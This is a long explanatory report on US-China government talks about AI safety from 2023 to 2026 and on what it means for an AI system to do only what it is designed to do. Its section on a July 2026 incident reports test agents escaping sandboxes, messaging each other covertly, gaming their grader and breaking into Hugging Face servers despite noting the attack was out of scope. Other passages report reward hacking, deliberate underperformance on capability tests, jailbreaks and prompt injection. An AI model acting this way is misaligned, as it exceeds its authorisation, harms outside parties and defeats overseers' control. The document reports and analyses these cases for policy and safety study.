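# AI safety as a subject of scientific dialogue between the United States and China

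## Background: how the two governments came to discuss AI safety

AI safety, on a narrow working definition, means ensuring that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do only what they are designed to do. The United States and China lead the world in building advanced systems, and their governments have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2023. That year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks, and their officials met once, in 2024. Contact then lapsed until 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of three summits between May and November.

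Officials and reporters usually mean more by "AI safety talks" than the working definition covers. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, lists five shared worries: hacking of infrastructure, AI help with building bioweapons, out-of-control AI agents, military use and mass surveillance. Only the out-of-control agents fall squarely under the definition.

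### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. One example is Mythos, which the US company Anthropic withheld from public release in 2026 to keep hackers from exploiting it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human intervention. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to search for trips, compare them and pay for one. Agents can also access systems that nobody told them to access. In 2026, the US company OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

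An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it exploits. Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red teamer might pose as a vaccine researcher and try to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

Diplomats use "Track 1" for official talks between governments, such as a meeting between the US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice premier. They use "Track 2" for unofficial meetings between experts, such as a workshop of American and Chinese university scientists, who cannot commit their governments to anything.

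Export controls are the US licensing rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and related technology. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the best chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier processor from the US company Nvidia (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

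### First contacts and a long gap, 2023 to early 2026

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but did not meet again. At the next APEC summit, in Peru in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

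Little further cooperation followed. In a May 2026 report carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, AFP linked this to China's determination to narrow the American lead. The news site Domino Theory said mutual distrust had also hampered the 2024 talks.

The change of US administration also made the subject a lower priority. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers to disclose safety test results to the government before releasing a model. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less burdensome regulation and faster innovation, and at the end of that year he issued an order meant to stop states from contradicting a national framework of light regulation. An administration with these priorities had no obvious reason to seek talks with China on AI risk.

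Domino Theory attributes the turn to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its ability to exploit software flaws. In June 2026 the administration set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing. Critics objected that the government kept its evaluation method secret and had cut staff at the agencies that would do the testing. The process would also cover only closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, so it would exclude China's openly downloadable models.

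Since 2023, interim rules in China have required companies to submit AI models to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for content security tests before public release. So by the time talks resumed, both governments had some procedure for examining models in advance, although the American one grew out of a fear of hacking and the Chinese one deals with what a model may tell the public.

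### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) lists few major new deals. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase repeated in every later announcement, and Trump would host Xi in Washington in the autumn.

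The summit produced an agreement to start talks on AI. On its first day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two "AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a "protocol" on the way forward. The following Tuesday, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Bessent named one specific purpose, keeping non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models. This concerns theft and misuse, so it is more a matter of AI security than of safety in the narrow sense. Guo spoke more broadly of promoting both the development and the governance of AI. Neither man gave a date or an agenda. Relations were also tense. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing US technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing had blocked the US company Meta from buying an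 AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

### The first dialogue and the September agreement

American and Chinese officials made preparatory contacts in late summer at meetings of the G20, the group of large economies that the United States chaired in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Bessent had what CNBC called "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese counterparts at a finance meeting. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at Chapel Hill, which discourage AI-specific legislation and ask governments to apply existing sector rules first. The principles provide little common ground because they concern how much to regulate and do not address what makes a system dangerous.

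The first proper session took place on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, during the eighth round of trade consultations in New York. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, in a report Wallstreetcn republished as *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, said the session was led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is also China's lead official for trade with the United States. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesman described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Officials from the two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva.

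Because the AI dialogue shares its leaders and calendar with tariff negotiations, a trade dispute can delay it. But the trade teams meet regularly and report to the two presidents, an advantage the Geneva delegations lacked.

In a first account of the results on 21 September, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Senior officials would meet again in about two months in Shenzhen, the southern Chinese city due to host the next APEC summit, to discuss AI risks and ways of communicating about them.

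Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of outcomes. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted its main points. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September. It lists AI seventh of eight items, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The State Council, China's cabinet, used the same wording, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted along with the American version.

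The two versions agree on the substance. There is to be a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, that is, for events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm or acts outside its authorised scope. (That gloss is a working one; neither government published a definition.) The differences are small:

- The White House wrote of "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, where Beijing wrote "AI".
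- In the American version the two countries "established" the dialogue; in the Chinese one they "agree on the establishment" of it.
- The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" according to Washington and "in November 2026" according to Beijing.

Neither list specifies who would take part or what they would discuss. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Outside its list of eight items, the Chinese ministry said the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but it did not connect that memorandum with the AI channel.

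The agreement came at the end of a month in which both governments had spoken dismissively of AI risk. A researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower frontier AI development, which set off a wide debate. Trump dismissed talk of an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" that would hand China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media suspected that the scare would favour the United States. By 24 September Xi was telling Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and guard together against the misuse of AI. Trump accepted the channel but said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, as Reuters recalled in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

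The September session had been too short for details. A Chinese participant in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to CCTV, that the two sides would take up specific issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary, republished as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, set out three directions for that meeting:

- a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major risk" or a serious loss of control;
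- rules for incident notices, covering which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report;
- a wider setting for AI governance, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

This was a Chinese wish list and not an agreed agenda, but it was more specific than anything the two governments had published.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

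Bessent gave the clearest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected each side to share its best methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

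The part about testing was new. The September announcements had covered only an exchange of views, while evaluation methods are technical knowledge that engineers can compare and try out. Testing is also the part of the official programme closest to the working definition of AI safety, because testing a system before release is one of the few ways to find out whether it does things its designers never intended. But Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests, he said, would not always coincide.

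### The Shenzhen summit of 19 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls with an interim rule. The rule increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, including through computing power rented from overseas data centres. According to a Bloomberg report in Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury also led the AI dialogue with China during the same few weeks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the rule.

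The summit went ahead in a friendly tone. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, cites a Chinese readout in which both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for their "relationship of strategic stability". The United States had not published its own readout when Bloomberg wrote. The only other public information about AI came from three men speaking separately.

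The state news agency Xinhua made Xi's remark public. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

On 20 November, Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Such an understanding would be much broader than the one in Peru, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But so far it rests on the US government's account, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains it. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on Centrum.cz, noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's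 account has no specific limits on military systems, and that Washington had not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

On the same day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change of position, since he had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, what form they would take or when they would be introduced (NPR report, WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). He has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so it is hard to tell how binding he means the guardrails to be. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had told AFP that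 an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing from Shenzhen contradicts that assessment.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The governments may count the Shenzhen summit itself as that exchange. Bessent had announced in September that officials would continue the AI talks there, and in his November speech he presented the meeting as a step in the dialogue.

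Two Chinese-language reports suggest that officials planned a separate session. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reports that both sides confirmed the 27th of the month as the date, were preparing through the trade mechanism, and had been in contact several times about the agenda and participants. No other known source gives that date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a comment piece by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November 2026, five days after the summit, has a caption that places the next dialogue later that month. Abiri proposed that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had promised to discuss.

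A separate session therefore seems the more likely plan. There is no known report that it happened, or that either side cancelled or postponed it. There is also no known announcement that the incident channel has started operating.

The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. According to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend. The meeting would be their fourth of the year. Reuters expected it to cover the unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. As of early December, neither government is known to have arranged anything on AI for Miami.

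## What it means for a system to do only what it is designed to do

The working definition of AI safety requires an AI system to do only what its designers meant it to do. An engineer can check this for a pressure valve, but two words in the definition are hard to apply to AI systems, and on some readings a chatbot that helps a poisoner counts as safe. "Designed" has at least three meanings, and "only" covers more than it first seems to.

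### What "designed" and "only" can mean

"Designed" can refer to a written specification, to what the developer intended or to what the user intended. Suppose a developer specifies that a travel agent program must book the cheapest fare on the traveller's dates, and it books a flight with a nineteen-hour stopover. The program has met its specification, but the traveller didn't want that flight, and the developer probably didn't either. Now suppose the developer earns a commission from one airline and built the program to favour it. When the program books a more expensive flight with that airline, it does what the developer intended but not what the traveller intended.

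Writers on the subject often pass over this difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, defines reliability as how far a system functions "as intended by the developer or user". This definition doesn't settle cases where the developer and the user want different things. A Brookings article on US-China cooperation mentions only users, proposing that the two countries exchange methods for ensuring that public models "do what their users intend them to do". This is close to the working definition, but a model that helps a user commit fraud would also meet the Brookings standard.

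A written specification is easier for an outsider to check than the developer's or the user's intention, which matters if the outsider works for a rival government. But specifications contain mistakes and leave things out. The developer's intention can fill the gaps, though it exists only in people's heads, and colleagues at one company may disagree about it. The user's intention matters most to the traveller with the bad booking and is no use against the poisoner. In practice, one has to start from the specification and use the developer's intention for cases it doesn't cover.

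The word "only" rules out extra actions even when the task succeeds. If the travel program books the right flight but reads the traveller's medical correspondence along the way, it does not meet the definition. To apply the definition, testers therefore have to examine everything the system did, not just the result.

Read literally, the phrase "only what it is designed to do" doesn't require a system to do anything. A smoke alarm without a battery meets this definition, and so does a chatbot that refuses every request. A sensible fix is to count a failure to act as a behaviour, so that an alarm that stays silent during a fire violates the definition. The definition then also covers ordinary errors, since nobody designs a system to make them. The *International AI Safety Report* lists, among other failures, a chatbot inventing a court case for a legal brief.

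### Why a trained model has no complete design

The drawing for a valve specifies the pressure at which the valve should open and the acceptable error. An inspector can check the finished valve against those figures on a test bench. When a valve or bridge fails, investigators can ask whether the design was wrong or the builders departed from it. They can ask much the same question about conventional software, because programmers wrote every line and the fault is somewhere in those lines.

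The developers of a frontier model write a training procedure rather than writing the model's behaviour directly. The procedure adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, until the model scores well on a mathematical objective, commonly predicting the next word in a text. The developers want a product that gives people accurate and helpful information, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this goal only partly aligns with the training objective. Developers add further training to make the model refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't always carry over to new situations. For example, people can sometimes get past the refusals by writing in a language that was rare in the training data.

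Inspecting a finished model also does not reveal its design. Information about a subject is spread across many parameters, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour.

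Developers write documents about how a model should behave, and many give it standing instructions at the start of each conversation. These texts record what the developers want without determining what the model does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares testing before release with crash tests for cars, but notes that the comparison is limited because developers update models after release and users discover abilities that nobody knew about.

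### The condition and two ways to fail it

The definition comes down to a simple condition: for every input in the range of use, the system's behaviour lies within the permitted set. In symbols, let X be the range of use, B(x) everything the system might do when it receives input x, and P(x) everything it may do. The system is safe if

B(x) ⊆ P(x) for every x in X.

An input here means everything the system receives, including documents, web pages and its permissions. The permitted set depends on the input. For example, the system may pay for a flight if the traveller asked for a booking, but not if the traveller asked only for a comparison. B(x) is a set because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers.

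For a valve, X is a range of pressures and P(x) fits on one line of its engineering drawing, but a general chatbot's X includes anything a person might type, and nobody can write out its P(x) in full.

A developer can fail the condition by getting the permitted set wrong. This often happens because the training reward is a poor substitute for the real aim, a problem researchers call goal misspecification. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems improved on the researchers' chosen measure because they became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but they became no better at producing correct answers.

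A developer can also choose the right permitted set and still miss bad behaviour in testing. Another group trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. While the coin stayed in one place, "collect the coin" and "go to that spot" produced identical behaviour, so no amount of testing on the original levels could have revealed which goal the agent had learned.

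Standard tests also miss subtler faults. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. Leading models also regularly identify test prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower on tests of their abilities after being told that a high score would bring restrictions. The test itself may therefore change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

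### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the tests are fair and the system passes all of them. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

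A tester who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can say, with 95% confidence, that the system fails at most about once in 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that limit still allows about 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot establish that. The tester would need three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day, and more than a billion to lower it to one a year.

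How much 1,000 failures a day matter depends on whether they are, say, misspelt words or instructions for growing a pathogen. Even a low rate can also involve many people when a system is widely used. Platform data in the *International AI Safety Report* suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis. This figure illustrates only the scale, since it counts people in distress and not ChatGPT's errors.

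The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which is rarely fully true. Three thousand rewordings of a hundred requests provide little more evidence than a hundred tests, for which the limit is 3%. A medical system that passed its tests in one hospital can fail in another, partly because the tests did not resemble its use there.

The failure rate on ordinary requests also gives little reassurance when people are hunting for failures. A fraudster tries one version of a request after another until something works, and may then tell others. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Red teaming is the better tool here, but it finds weaknesses without yielding a failure rate.

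Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* argues that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot support safety guarantees. This is right, since no number of passed tests proves that a system does only what it is designed to do. Testing is still worth doing, because one confirmed failure proves that the system does not meet that condition.

### How the definition differs from alignment

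Alignment means making a system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. It overlaps with the working definition but is not the same. A model with the right goal may still misread an X-ray, an error nobody designed it to make. A model with a bad goal may do no harm for years because its operators keep it off the internet, check its actions and can shut it down. The Brookings article treats such "control techniques" as a separate subject alongside alignment.

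Some writers also use alignment more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a system as misaligned if its behaviour tends to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Society may well object to a system that does exactly what its maker designed, and the working definition does not cover that objection.

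The definition does have a practical advantage over alignment. Researchers can't observe a model's goal directly, so they infer it from behaviour in varied situations, as they did by moving the coin. Two teams may draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. They can more easily settle whether a system sent a message it had no permission to send, which matters especially if they don't trust each other.

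### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into target software through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers, gained access to limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

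OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says that no human directed them. OpenAI also let outside investigators examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

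The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Stuck agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack served mainly to find out how this program worked. OpenAI also names the search for ready-made solutions as a main cause. Either way, the effort was pointless, because most of the agents already had the hidden string and OpenAI's marking program didn't check how they had obtained it.

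The case is useful for the definition because OpenAI wanted these agents to hack. They were permitted to attack the test software through the specified flaw, but not to take the same kind of action against anybody else. A rule against hacking would have made the test impossible, so the restriction depended on the word "only". The three readings of "designed" also agree here, because the written instructions limited the agents to one flaw in one target, and OpenAI, as both developer and user, intended nothing more.

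Transcripts that investigators read in August show that agents described the attack as outside the scope of their task, in the working notes that the models write as they go, and then carried on. This contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack quickly took part. A few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Clearer instructions alone would therefore probably not have prevented the break-in.

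The outside investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and kept to questions agreed with the company. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents to sift it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also didn't examine how the behaviour had developed in training.

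OpenAI's own account is the only source on that question. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour even though the developers didn't permit it, a problem researchers call reward hacking. An OpenAI team noticed the messages between agents in late May, and on 27 June staff who had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run advised that there was no need to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

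The incident also shows why one has to define "the system". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In a later OpenAI test, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The same model can therefore fail in the laboratory and do much better as a product. However, the lower rate is still above zero, and the figure comes from OpenAI itself.

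Nor is this an isolated case. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### A criminal, a weapon and a harmful design

Suppose a criminal persuades a chatbot to explain how to break into a bank's network. If the developer trained it to refuse, the chatbot has acted outside its design, even though it did what its user wanted. The definition covers this case only if "designed" refers to what the developer specified or intended. If the criminal instead asks for a polite letter from a bank and uses it to cheat pensioners, the chatbot has done what its developer built it to do, so making it follow its design more reliably would not have protected the pensioners.

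Even the first case becomes doubtful with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. A criminal with some skill can remove the safeguards and train the model for fraud. Because he is then its developer, the model is working as designed when it helps him commit fraud.

Sometimes the criminal attacks the system itself. In an attack called prompt injection, he might hide instructions on a web page so that an agent reading the page sends him its user's private documents. This is an AI security problem, but the agent also fails the working definition of safety, because neither its developer nor its user wanted it to follow a stranger's instructions. Engineers trying to fix the problem will hardly distinguish between security and safety.

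Suppose an army builds a drone to find and destroy tanks without asking an operator first, and it destroys only tanks. Under the working definition, the drone is safe. It would be unsafe only if it departed from its design, for example by mistaking an ambulance for a tank. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding would limit what armies may design or how they may use it, whereas the definition covers only whether a weapon works as designed.

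Civilian systems can also do harm by working properly. AI companions are chatbots built to engage people emotionally, and some have tens of millions of users. Research on them is at an early stage. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. If a company designs a companion to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, and it does, any resulting harm comes from the design. Mass surveillance, one of the five worries on AFP's list, raises the same problem. Under the definition, a camera network that recognises every face correctly is safer than one that makes mistakes, but it is much worse for a dissident.

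Reading "designed" as "properly designed" could deal with these cases, since a cruel or unlawful purpose would then count as a defect. The definition would cover most of what people fear from AI. But American and Chinese officials would first have to agree on which purposes are proper, and they disagree about that more than about almost any engineering question.

### The definition as a subject for talks

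The *International AI Safety Report* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups, and the working definition covers only one of them well.

| Risk group | Examples | Does the working definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons | Only where a model oversteps limits that its developer set |
| Malfunctions | Invented facts, faulty code, loss of control | Yes |
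| Systemic risks | Lost jobs, weaker critical thinking, dependence on AI companions | Mostly not, because systems can cause these while working as designed |

The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet this definition, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. But by August OpenAI was calling the break-in a "warning shot" and saying that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

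In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests organising the agenda of the government dialogue around the same three groups. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Under malfunctions, Xiao lists evaluation methods, testing before release, incident reporting, risk classification and responsible release. A joint technical group could meet regularly to compare experience.

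Defining safety narrowly, as a system doing only what it is designed to do, lets each government decide for itself what its systems are for. An American and a Chinese engineer may disagree completely about what a chatbot should tell people about politics and still compare ways of checking whether it stays within the limits its developers set. Each country also has a selfish reason to care, because neither wants its own systems to act outside those limits.

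But Xiao sees misuse by non-state actors, rather than malfunctions, as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and thinks systemic risks, such as harm to children, may be the least sensitive politically. Talks confined to the working definition would leave out most of both kinds of risk. They would also leave out the purpose Bessent gave in May, keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Xiao's misuse category is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which also includes attackers linked to governments. A proposal for talks between two governments would understandably leave those attackers out.

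Drawing the line at malfunctions also assumes that people can recognise them. The definition depends on what the designers intended, which the victim of an event usually can't see. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI only connected it with its own agents on 20 July, when it told Hugging Face. Until then, an accident in a test looked from the outside like an ordinary attack by unknown people. Both companies were private and OpenAI admitted its role within days, but Xiao worries that a government with little time and less trust would mistake such an accident for an attack by the other side and retaliate.

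## What each side means by safety, security and control

English speakers usually call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against deliberate attacks "security". Chinese has one everyday word for both, anquan (安全). A Chinese official who raises AI anquan may be thinking of a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, a thief who copies a model, or both, and the interpreter has to pick an English word on the spot.

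### Anquan in translation

The Chinese word anquan can mean either safety or security. The preceding word often shows which is meant, as in shipin anquan (food safety) and wangluo anquan (cybersecurity). Nuclear engineers use a separate term, anbao, for protecting a plant against theft and sabotage. Writers on AI generally do not make this distinction, so what a Chinese text appears to cover in English depends partly on whether its translator chooses "safety" or "security".

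In Shenzhen, for example, Xi wanted the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to Xinhua's English version, quoted by Rediff. An American official reading that will think of hackers and stolen models, but the usual Chinese term for "security risks", anquan fengxian, also covers malfunctions. If Xi used that term, his remark covers the whole working definition, most of which the English seems to leave out.

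An English translation can also hide the security meaning of anquan. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) prints a passage from China's AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese and English. The English version translates anquan hulan as "safety guardrails", which suggests measures that stop a model from misbehaving. But these guardrails must also stop data leaks and prompt injection attacks, which are security problems. They must also keep the model's output compliant, which in China includes following the rules on what a chatbot may tell the public.

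English texts sometimes use both "safe" and "secure" for what is probably the same Chinese word. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) draws twice on a working paper about autonomous weapons that China submitted to United Nations talks in 2022. In one passage, rules should make such weapons "secure, reliable, manageable", and in another, armies must ensure that the weapons are "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably used". An American negotiator could easily take these for separate demands, because in English a secure weapon is one that an enemy can't hack or steal, while a safely used one doesn't hit the wrong target.

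To resolve the ambiguity of anquan, the two sides would have to decide whether the word covers malfunctions, attacks or both in each sentence where it appears, and record the answer in both languages.

### What Chinese documents place under AI safety

The broadest Chinese statement is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide to AI risks and countermeasures. Its latest known edition, version 2.0, appeared in September 2025, a year after the first. A national committee for cybersecurity standards publishes it, which fits the broad sense of anquan. The first edition already covered bias, misinformation, hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over advanced systems.

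Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. In the loss-of-control scenario, an AI system makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Version 2.0 calls for developers to test regularly whether a model might escape control, and for tighter limits on using AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work. The regular testing is close to what Bessent offered to discuss in November 2026.

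Chinese scholars also use "AI safety" broadly. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian argues for AI safety talks by pointing to cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and large-scale disinformation. Her colleague Sun Chenghao separates technical risks, such as loss of control, invented facts and the difficulty of explaining a model's output, from risks in how people apply the technology, such as terrorist use and deepfakes. Sun's technical group comes close to the working definition, so the narrow idea is familiar in Beijing, but as one part of a larger subject.

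China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, called its emergence a "pivotal moment" for the governance of frontier AI in China. Sources differ on its age. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives June 2025 as the founding date, but the association had already presented itself around the Paris AI summit that February. (MIRI is an American research institute that warns about AI beyond human ability.)

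The association's leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". American scientists worried about loss of control would find people there who share the worry. But the association does not decide which models reach the Chinese public. Americans who want to discuss those decisions would need to talk to the Cyberspace Administration, whose tests deal largely with content.

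### What the American government places under it

The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its remit. The department told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI was also to arrange voluntary testing with developers, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

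Most of this work is AI security rather than safety in the narrow sense. CAISI is an obvious American partner for comparing test methods, but part of its job is to find fault with Chinese models, which is awkward for a dialogue with China. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Chinese engineers may wonder whether anything they explain about their testing will appear in the next such report.

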